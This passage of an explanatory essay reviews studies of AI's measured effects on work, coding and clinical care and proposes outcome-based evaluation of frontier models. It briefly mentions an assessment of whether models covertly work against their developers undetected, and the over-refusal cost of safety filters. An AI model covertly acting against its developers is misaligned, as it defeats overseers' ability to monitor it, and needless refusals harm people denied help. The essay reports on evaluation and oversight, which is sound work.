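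Corpus and colleagues also studied 4,611 people who wrote two petitions and report that access was associated with worse results, but this evidence is weaker. Among people who gained access between their petitions, the odds of a comment on the second were 0.75 times the odds on the first. The ratio was 0.83 for people who never had access and 0.66 for people who had it both times. The odds fell most in a group whose access had not changed, so it is doubtful that gaining access caused the decline.

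A comment is itself a surrogate. People start petitions to change a decision, and the study did not measure how often they succeeded.

### Customer support and pay

The clearest gain is in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages during 2020 and 2021. The assistant used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to suggest replies during text chats with customers. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour.

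That measure combines throughput with an outcome:

issues resolved per hour = chats handled per hour × share of chats resolved

Most of the gain came from handling more chats. The share resolved also rose slightly, and customers were less likely to ask for a manager, so on average the extra speed did not make service worse for customers. The least experienced agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The staggered rollout largely controls for trends over time and fixed differences between agents.

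Pay and hours are outcomes for workers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, and linked their answers to administrative records. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not. This reduces the bias that arises because keen users differ from other people, though employers that encourage chatbots may also differ from those that don't.

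Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or recorded hours, and the confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than 1%. The surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024, before most workers had tools that could complete long tasks on their own.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In a later account, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%).

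On average, the developers thought AI had cut their time by roughly 20%, which overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they were wrong by more than 20 points.

The slowdown itself is less certain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a P value below 0.005 for new causal claims, but METR's confidence interval implies one of about 0.03. The result also comes from early-2025 tools used on large codebases that the developers already knew well.

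METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

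Some developers refused to take part in METR's study. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work.

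In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on 70 of them and eight hours on the other 30.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1,000 | 690 | 31% |
| Only the 70 with small savings | 700 | 630 | 10% |

Randomisation gives a sound estimate in both rows, but the second row covers only the tasks the developer is willing to do by hand. This selection happens before randomisation, and we can't tell from the submitted data how large its effect is.

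The first row may also overstate the benefit. Some developers told METR that they now choose tasks that suit AI. If a developer would never have spent ten hours on one of those 30 tasks by hand, AI has let them do extra work rather than saved them eight hours, and the benefit depends on what that work is worth.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either with or without AI throughout. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but those who dislike working without AI could still decline to take part. This problem will grow as people come to rely on these tools, which is a good reason to set up a holdout group at launch.

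Many organisations ask users to estimate the benefit instead. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but that the project hardly needed.

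Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also over-represent enthusiasts.

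### From writing code to useful software

Developers save their work in small batches called commits. When a change is ready, they submit it as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before merging into the shared code. A release packages the merged changes for users. Pull requests are easy to count, and a company can merge more of them without improving its product.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. These tools can carry out a series of coding steps by themselves. The engineers merged 24% more pull requests than a model based on non-users predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted for the four months of the study. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, acknowledge that merging a pull request is not the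 same as delivering value.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer, in June 2025, set a target of doubling merged pull requests within a year. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI use by individual developers explains only part of the rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Averaged over all the months since adoption, the same kind of regression gives a 22% gain. Newer estimators, which avoid using earlier adopters as controls, give 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the usual level. These methods count a steep rise in early 2026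 as a calendar effect because everyone's output rose at once. Some of that rise may still have come from AI, such as automated reviewers that served the whole company. By then few developers were working without AI, which left almost no comparison group.

Human review became the bottleneck, as the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

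The quality measures held steady. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault. He and colleagues had no data on defects that reached customers or on service failures, so they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

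*Speed at the Cost of Quality* compares 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases persisted. Complex code is harder to change, and the study's further analysis suggests that this slowed later work. Warnings and complexity are surrogates for what users experience, such as crashes or missing features.

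Service incidents come closer to an outcome. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, reports figures from the analytics company Faros AI, which monitors 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual output had risen, but bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had risen several times faster. Bugs per developer would increase even if the code were no worse, because each developer now ships more of it. Incidents per pull request adjusts for the number of pull requests, but it would still rise if each one contained more code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Incidents per user or hours of lost service would be better measures. The figures also come from a vendor, and they compare one period with another, so other changes over time could have contributed.

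*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools reaches the final product. Using data on more than 100,000 developers, it matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Comparing with the earlier year keeps hidden AI users out of the control group, but changes between the two years could bias the estimate. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

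| Stage | Output after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production function in which later human work limits the value of earlier output. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

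Y is finished output, A is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimate of 0.25 means that ρ is −3. If A and H both start at 1, then Y is 1. Raising A to 2.8 while H stays the same gives

Y = (½ × 2.8⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Even unlimited code would raise Y only to about 1.26. Like the hospital with ten CT slots, the software team cannot finish more work than its slowest step allows. But companies can change H, and therefore the limit, by hiring reviewers or automating more of the review.

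Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. A larger share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find good ones. This part of the study has no control group, so it cannot show what app use would have been without AI. It also excludes software that companies build for internal use.

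Long-term trends make even simple counts of software releases hard to interpret. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), an analysis by the research company Answer.AI, reports that software packages created after ChatGPT's launch had 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 in 2019, before AI coding tools were in common use. Tools that automate testing and publishing are an equally plausible cause of the increase.

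### The clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. Its AI Consult software analyses the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. Every clinician who answered a survey said the software had improved care.

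Reviewers judged those errors from the written records. Software that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could therefore make care look better even when patients receive the same treatment. Measuring patients' recovery avoids this problem.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran from April to July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A panel of experts judged the primary outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

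| | With AI | Without AI | Odds ratio, adjusted (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Expert rating of the recorded diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Expert rating of the treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

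Experts rated the recorded decisions clearly higher with AI, but treatment failure did not differ significantly. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news release from NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centres involved, gives the process result in its title and the lack of a significant change in outcomes in its first sentence.

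The crude failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. The likely reason is that the investigators randomised clinicians, who work at different clinics and see very different numbers of patients. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm but 9% of those in the control arm. If 4% of treatments failed there and 1% failed elsewhere, and the software had no effect, the failure rate would be 1.7% in the AI arm and 1.3% in the control arm. Adjusting for the clinic removes this difference, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate of the software's effect.

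That figure corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The data suggest a benefit, but the trial was too small to confirm it. By the sample-size formula used earlier for interval cancers, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each arm, more than twice as many as the trial had. Allowing for similar results among patients of the same clinician would raise the number further. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial of deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients.

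The software could also help only when clinicians acted on its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. If clinicians used the alerts better, the effect might be larger, and a later trial could test this.

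A single case can be more persuasive than an average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect that she says she would have missed on any other day. She may be right. A benefit to one child in 1,000 would be far too rare for the trial to detect, and a missed heart defect might cause no trouble within 14 days. But her account depends on a guess about what she would have done without the software, the kind of guess METR's developers got wrong.

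The trial did find one small financial gain. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI, while the model cost $0.04 per patient to run. This comparison excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software. Patients were equally satisfied in both arms, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in each.

### Trials of AI note-taking

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two scribes or continue their usual practice for two months. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group (interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The reduction with Microsoft's DAX was 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

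These are intention-to-treat effects, and the doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla had no effect on the other visits, it cut writing time by roughly 30% in the visits where doctors used it. But doctors probably chose visits that suited it, so a hospital could not expect the same reduction from using it in every visit.

The trial measured time and doctors' stress, but not whether patients recovered better. Doctors reported occasional errors in the notes that could have affected care. Agweyu and colleagues report that a pilot trial in Japan found that notes drafted with a language model and checked by a clinician were better in every category than those written without it. Better notes could help the next doctor who treats the patient, but showing this would require following patients over later visits.

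A shorter working day is an outcome for the doctor. A hospital could justify a scribe on that basis if it also showed that patients did no worse.

### Where outcomes improved

For each study, the table lists the gains in the work, what the researchers know about outcomes, and how the study dealt with secular trends and selection effects.

| Study | Period of AI use | Change in the work | Outcome | Trends and selection |
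|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions, Corpus and colleagues | 2023 | 49% longer, rated better | No improvement in comments or signatures | Largely handled, but with one control country |
| Customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2020–21 | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Slightly larger share of chats resolved | Largely handled by a staggered rollout |
| Pay, Humlum and Vestergaard | 2023–24 | About 3% of time saved | No effect on pay or hours above 1% | Largely handled through employers' policies |
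| Coding at one company, He and colleagues | 2025–26 | About 1.5 times as many pull requests | Not measured | Trends handled, selection partly |
| Coding and apps, Demirer and colleagues | 2022–26 | 2.8 times as many commits | No rise in use of new apps | Partly handled for developers, not for app use |
| Clinics, Agweyu and colleagues | 2025 | Better-rated diagnoses and plans | No significant change in treatment failure | Handled by randomisation |
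| Note-taking, Lukac and colleagues | 2024–25 | Up to 9.5% less writing time | Patients' health not measured | Handled by randomisation |

Customer support is the clearest exception to the pattern of large changes in the work and little measurable change in outcomes. The assistant helped at the last step, where a correct reply may solve the customer's problem, whereas a petition still needs readers and code needs reviewers and users. There was also room to improve, since new agents often did not know the answer. In the Penda clinics, 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without AI, so there were few failures left for the software to prevent.

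This explanation fits only a handful of studies and could be wrong, but it suggests looking for outcome gains where inexperienced people deal directly with the public and often fail.

The age of the models also limits what we can conclude about current systems. The outcome studies with a sound comparison group used models from 2020 to 2025, while the studies of 2026 coding agents mostly counted output. Newer models may help patients or customers more, or fail in ways the older ones did not.

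## What can evaluators of frontier models borrow from clinical imaging?

Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, mostly test what the models can do. Methods from clinical imaging would also let them study what happens to people after a model is released. These methods need a defined outcome, a record of who had the system and when, and a similar group without it. Unlike many screening programmes, developers of frontier models seldom have all three, though some of the gaps are easy to close.

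### Decisions to make before launch

The organisation that uses a model is usually in the best position to name the outcome and the estimand, because it knows what the people it serves need. For example, a hospital that buys a model to draft discharge letters could record that it wants to know how giving ward doctors the tool, rather than having them write the letters themselves, affects 30-day readmissions among all adults discharged between January and June. A developer cannot specify the outcome and estimand for every customer, but it can for the uses it advertises. A regulator could require developers to do so before a product goes on sale for high-stakes work.

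The choice of outcome matters a great deal when evaluating hiring software. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that clicks and applications mix together which jobs a platform showed people, which jobs they wanted and which they were qualified for. An employer would learn more from how many vacancies it filled and how many recruits stayed at least a year.

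Wilder and Zhou want researchers to publish their analysis plan and the outcomes they will measure before they collect any data. Many journals require this for field experiments, but machine learning conferences do not. Wilder and Zhou propose that authors should at least have to declare whether they did it. They also advise researchers to use a small pilot to test whether a system is workable, without making claims about its impact.

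Developers often release new products in stages to limit load and catch faults early. If the first customers are those who asked first or paid most, they will differ from the rest. A developer could instead draw lots among the companies on its waiting list, which would not lengthen the average wait. It should randomise whole companies rather than individual users, because colleagues share work and tips. A government that funds AI for public services could also draw lots among sites, and pay only those that have submitted baseline data. England's AI Diagnostic Fund asked for baseline data, but the data it received had gaps.

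When a product has millions of users, a holdout can be a small share of them. A developer with ten million users could keep 1%, or 100,000 people, on the old version for six months. If it had data on an outcome that affects 5% of users, it could reliably detect a change of about 0.2 percentage points. A customer organisation would need to hold out a larger share, and should hold out whole teams rather than individuals. Holding people back from AI altogether becomes harder with time, as Becker, Rush and colleagues found in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), their account of METR's second trial of software developers.

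### Records, checks and publication

The developer has records of who used which version of a model and when, while hospitals, employers and public registers have records of what happened to people afterwards. A customer can link the two by recording a case number and model version each time staff use the model, provided that the developer supplies the version. If the customer randomises access by team, it needs only the list of teams with access and each team's outcomes, so it does not have to link individual records.

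A negative control can be simple. Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its website but not its payroll system, and faults on the website fall by 20%. If payroll faults also fall by 20%, a better testing routine or a quiet year is a more likely cause than the agent. The control is imperfect, because developers may use the time the agent saves them to work on the payroll system. A regulator could ask for at least one negative control with every claim based on a before-and-after comparison.

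Vendor employees co-wrote two of the largest studies of mammography AI, PRAIM and ASSURE. A model developer could reduce doubts about the independence of its own studies by giving outside statisticians the raw data and the analysis plan. Independent checks also catch honest mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

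METR set a useful precedent when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differ, so readers can see how its opinion changed after Anthropic responded.

LungIMPACT's final result matters to hospitals because it corrected a favourable interim one. A model developer has little reason to publish a trial in which its product made no difference. Customers can put the right to publish trial results in the purchase contract. Regulators could follow US law on clinical trials, which requires many sponsors to post results within a year of finishing. A public list of planned studies would also show which studies never reported results.

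### Where frontier models differ from imaging software

Mammography software does one task, but people use a frontier model for thousands. An average effect across all of them would mean little, because small gains in most uses could hide large harms in a few. Evaluators can choose a few uses where mistakes could do serious harm, such as medical advice or benefit claims, and study each separately, though this leaves out any use that nobody thought to study. *Principles and Guidelines* advises treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and software, not about AI in general.

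A screening programme also has a register of the women it invited and can look them up later in cancer and death records. A chatbot company may not know whether two accounts belong to one person, let alone whether that person's health improved. Evaluators can work inside organisations that already keep registers, such as hospitals, schools and job centres. They can also recruit volunteers, give a random half of them free access, and follow everyone for a year. However, people use chatbots differently at home and at work, and those who agree to a year of follow-up are not typical users.

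The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported interval cancers in 2026. A developer might replace a frontier model many times in that period. One solution is to change the estimand from the effect of a single version to the effect of having the latest version throughout the year, compared with not having the system. This comparison matches the choice customers face. But the result averages over versions that may no longer exist, and a harmful update could go unnoticed if several others were beneficial. Testing a fixed version gives a clearer result, but that result may soon be out of date.

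Spillover, where giving a tool to some people affects others, can make a useless product look valuable. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and an evaluator gives a random 50 of them an AI tool that polishes applications. Seven people with the tool get jobs and three without it do, so the tool seems to raise the chance of a job from 6% to 14%. But with only ten jobs, ten people would be hired even if all 100 applicants had the tool. To detect this, the evaluator would have to randomise whole towns or occupations and count the jobs filled in each. That takes many towns, and people who commute or work online would still make the comparison less reliable.

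Outcome studies also need data that companies or their users have good reasons to protect. A company that joined people's chats to their health records would hold a dataset more sensitive than either. It could instead send a statistics office only account codes and dates of access. The office would match these to its registers and return totals for each group. Researchers would then know whether outcomes changed but not which conversations were responsible. They would also have to trust the company's list of who had access, unless an outside assessor checked it.

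A company that postpones a product for six months to study it may lose customers to a rival with no evidence. Releasing the product to customers in random order avoids most of the delay, but a company that publishes a disappointing result still loses sales, which a rival can avoid by never running a study. Rules that apply to every company would help more than voluntary promises.

### A design for 40 teams

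Suppose an insurance company has 40 teams that each handle 50 new household claims a month. It plans to introduce an office agent, which is software that uses a frontier model to read documents, draft letters and update records by itself.

The company first defines a failed claim as one where the customer is still waiting for a decision after 30 days, or where the decision is overturned within the next 60. The primary outcome is the share of all claims received that fail, whether or not anyone used the agent on them. At present 20% fail. Some customers accept a wrong decision without complaining, so independent reviewers also check 60 random claims from each team, without knowing which teams had the agent. The company also records letters drafted and claims closed per handler, but these are process metrics and do not decide the result.

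The rollout has four steps:

1. Rank the teams by their failure rate from July to December, and pair each team with its neighbour in the ranking.
2. Toss a coin within each pair. The 20 winners get the agent in January, and the company keeps the same version of it until the end of September.
3. Compare the two groups on claims that arrived from January to June. The last outcomes are known at the end of September.
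4. If the results justify it, give the agent to 14 of the waiting teams in October. The other six, chosen at random in advance, stay without it for another year.

Claims must go to the teams by rota throughout, or managers could send easier ones to the teams with the agent. The number and type of claims each team receives are negative controls, because the agent should not affect either.

The analysis uses one figure per team:

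Fⱼ = a + δZⱼ + γBⱼ + eⱼ

Fⱼ is team j's failure rate from January to June, Bⱼ is its rate in the six months before, and Zⱼ is 1 if it had the agent and 0 if not. δ is the intention-to-treat effect, and eⱼ is the part of a team's result that the other terms do not explain. The company can also check the P value against the possible results of the coin tosses. Twenty tosses have about a million possible results, compared with the six possible orders in the Houston stroke trial.

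The sample looks large, at 6,000 claims in each group. But claims handled by the same team are not independent, just as patients at the same hospital are not. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of all the variation that lies between teams. The company can estimate it from past records. With m claims per team, the variance is larger than for independent claims by a factor called the design effect:

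design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.02, about two thirds of the teams have underlying failure rates between 14% and 26%. Each team has 300 claims in six months, so the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.02 ≈ 7. The 6,000 claims are worth about 860 independent ones, and the smallest change that the company has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 860) ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 percentage points. If the claims were independent, it would be 2.0 points.

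If the correlation between a team's rates in the two periods is 0.7, adjusting for each team's earlier rate multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71, which brings it down to about 1.4 points. The company could then reliably detect a fall from 20% to 16%. With the P value threshold of 0.005 from *Principles and Guidelines*, the fall would have to be about five points to be reliably detected. Doubling the claims per team would cut the unadjusted standard error by less than 4%, while doubling the number of teams would cut it by 29%.

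Before launch, the company also decides how large a benefit would matter. In this example, the agent is worth having for customers' sake only if it prevents at least three failures per 100 claims. The table shows how the company would interpret five possible results. In all five, handlers close 20% more claims.

| Change in failures per 100 claims (95% confidence interval) | Change in wrong decisions found by reviewers | Conclusion |
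|---|---|---|
| 5 fewer (8 fewer to 2 fewer) | None | Customers benefit |
| 2 fewer (5 fewer to 1 more) | None | Undecided, so add teams or wait longer |
| No change (2.8 fewer to 2.8 more) | None | Evidence against a benefit of the size that matters |
| 4 more (1 more to 7 more) | None | Customers are worse off |
| 5 fewer (8 fewer to 2 fewer) | 4 more per 100 | Faster but worse decisions, which counts against benefit |

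In the third case the company might still keep the agent to save money, but it should not tell customers that service has improved. It should also expect the second case, because if the agent prevents three failures per 100 claims, this design has only slightly better than an even chance of a statistically significant result. The six teams that wait longer provide a weaker check, since comparing them with the other 34 would detect only a change of about 5.5 points or more.

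The same design works for a coding agent. The outcome could be hours of lost service or faults that customers report, per 1,000 customers. Time per task would be a poor choice even as a process metric, because Becker and colleagues could not measure it reliably for developers who ran several agents at once.

### Safety measures are process metrics too

Developers report how many harmful requests their models refuse, how many their filters block and how many accounts they close. These figures describe a safety team's work, but the outcome is how many people come to harm. Account closures may rise because the team got better at finding criminals, broadened its definition of misuse, or faced more criminals.

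A before-and-after count is especially misleading when attackers move to another model. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 fraud groups active in a country use one company's model to write their messages, and the company introduces a stricter filter.

| Fraud groups active per month | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Using the company's model | 300 | 60 |
| Using another model or none | 700 | 900 |
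| Total | 1,000 | 960 |

The company sees an 80% fall in fraud. But of the 240 groups that left, 200 switched to another tool and only 40 gave up, so fraud in the country fell by 4%. The filter may have done more good if the other models write less convincing messages, or less if the groups moved somewhere that nobody monitors them. Counting victims and money lost in bank and police records, whichever tool the criminals used, would capture both possibilities.

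If the company introduced the filter in some countries before others, an evaluator could compare fraud losses between the two groups. But criminals often work across borders and might shift to victims in countries that didn't have the filter yet. The difference in losses would then overstate the filter's benefit.

Safety teams face a version of verification bias. They mainly investigate accounts their filters flag, so they know little about the misuse the filters miss. The equivalent of an interval cancer is a harm that comes to light after the model helped someone cause it. A team can check a random sample of unflagged conversations for missed cases, but if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one. Sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the filter's cutoff would find more. Automated reviewers could read many more conversations,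 although they may miss the same ones as the filter. Any such review also intrudes on the privacy of innocent users.

Filters have false alarms as well. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, give the example of a filter that searches for the term "self-harm" and would treat a public health campaign the same way as a person in crisis. A refusal rate combines prevented harm with help that someone needed and did not get, so a developer should measure the two separately.

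Evaluators cannot use outcomes to guide decisions about very rare disasters. Suppose a safeguard halves the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a year with no catastrophe is 99% without the safeguard and 99.5% with it, so one such year is almost no evidence that the safeguard works, and even ten would be weak evidence. Evaluators therefore have to rely on surrogates and test each link between the safeguard and the harm, as Sasieni and colleagues recommend for cancer screening.

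One such test is an uplift study, in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a task than people without it. For safety work, the task is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that organisations use the word "uplift" differently. The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help with real-world harmful tasks. A reader should therefore check exactly which effect a study estimates.

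### Current proposals and rules

*Principles and Guidelines* sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. The principles cover whether a trial's measure captures what matters, whether the AI caused the difference, who the result applies to, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can check the work. The framework focuses on how well people perform with AI, so it fits a trial of claims handlers more directly than a trial of their customers. An evaluator can still apply it to the 40 teams by choosing a customer outcome to measure. The guidelines cover only randomised trials, but much of the advice would also improve a quasi-experiment.

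FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, starts from what people do with AI. Schwartz and Waters describe a testing sandbox in which large panels of remote participants carry out realistic tasks with commercial systems, then explain how they used, adapted or abandoned those systems. A "metrics hub" turns these accounts into indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience. Schwartz and Waters compare today's evaluations to clinical trials, and want to add something more like monitoring a medicine after its approval.

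FRAME could show a manager that staff spend an hour correcting each AI draft, which a benchmark would miss. It would also help evaluators decide which outcomes to study. But Schwartz and Waters aim for descriptive evidence, which does not show how people would have done without the system. FRAME would need a randomly chosen comparison group to measure benefit. Its tasks are also stand-ins for real work.

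Third-party assurance has a similar limit. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure in which outside reviewers interview everyone from managers to affected communities and rate a system against best practice at each stage. They tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Their rubric covers both process and results, but they do not try to show that a better process causes better results. They say this would take long studies across several fields, and until someone does them, a good rating is a process metric.

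The EU AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, makes monitoring a legal obligation. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. This is meant to check that the systems still comply with the Act, and it does not require a comparison group. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also track and report serious incidents. Incident reports can reveal unexpected harms, but they cannot show how many incidents would have happened without the model. A developer could therefore meet all these duties without knowing whether its users are better off.

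In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in everyday use and detect when it drifts. Such monitoring can show whether a device still works as expected, which is necessary but not sufficient for patients to benefit. The agency also lets manufacturers agree a plan for future updates in advance, including how they will test each one. Developers of frontier models could publish similar plans, stating which updates would trigger a new randomised comparison.

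### Can the new outside assessors study outcomes?

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

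OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that study how AI models behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as covering model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot fell short of the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had said he would grant, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but makes the same criticism.

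The table gives the terms of three assessments.

| Assessor | Question | Time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Is AI speeding up the company's research? | 11 weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Four months | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
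| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are the company's own alignment tests? | Six weeks | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

None of the three measures whether users are better off. METR's study comes closest to an outcome evaluation, because METR tried to estimate the effect of AI use on Anthropic. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

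That is a before-and-after comparison at a single company, and no part of Anthropic worked without AI as a control. METR tested the most obvious rival explanation, faster growth in computing power, and was confident that it does not account for the change. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers also cannot weigh much of the evidence themselves, because METR had to leave it out of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though it lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

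The current agreements could support outcome studies with a few changes. Assessors would need more time, because even the 40-team design takes nine months to produce its first result. They would also need partners outside the company, since a developer's servers hold records of use but rarely of what happened to people afterwards. Unlike outside researchers, assessors working inside the company could confirm that the release order was random, that the holdout never received the new version, and that the access list sent to a hospital or statistics office was complete.

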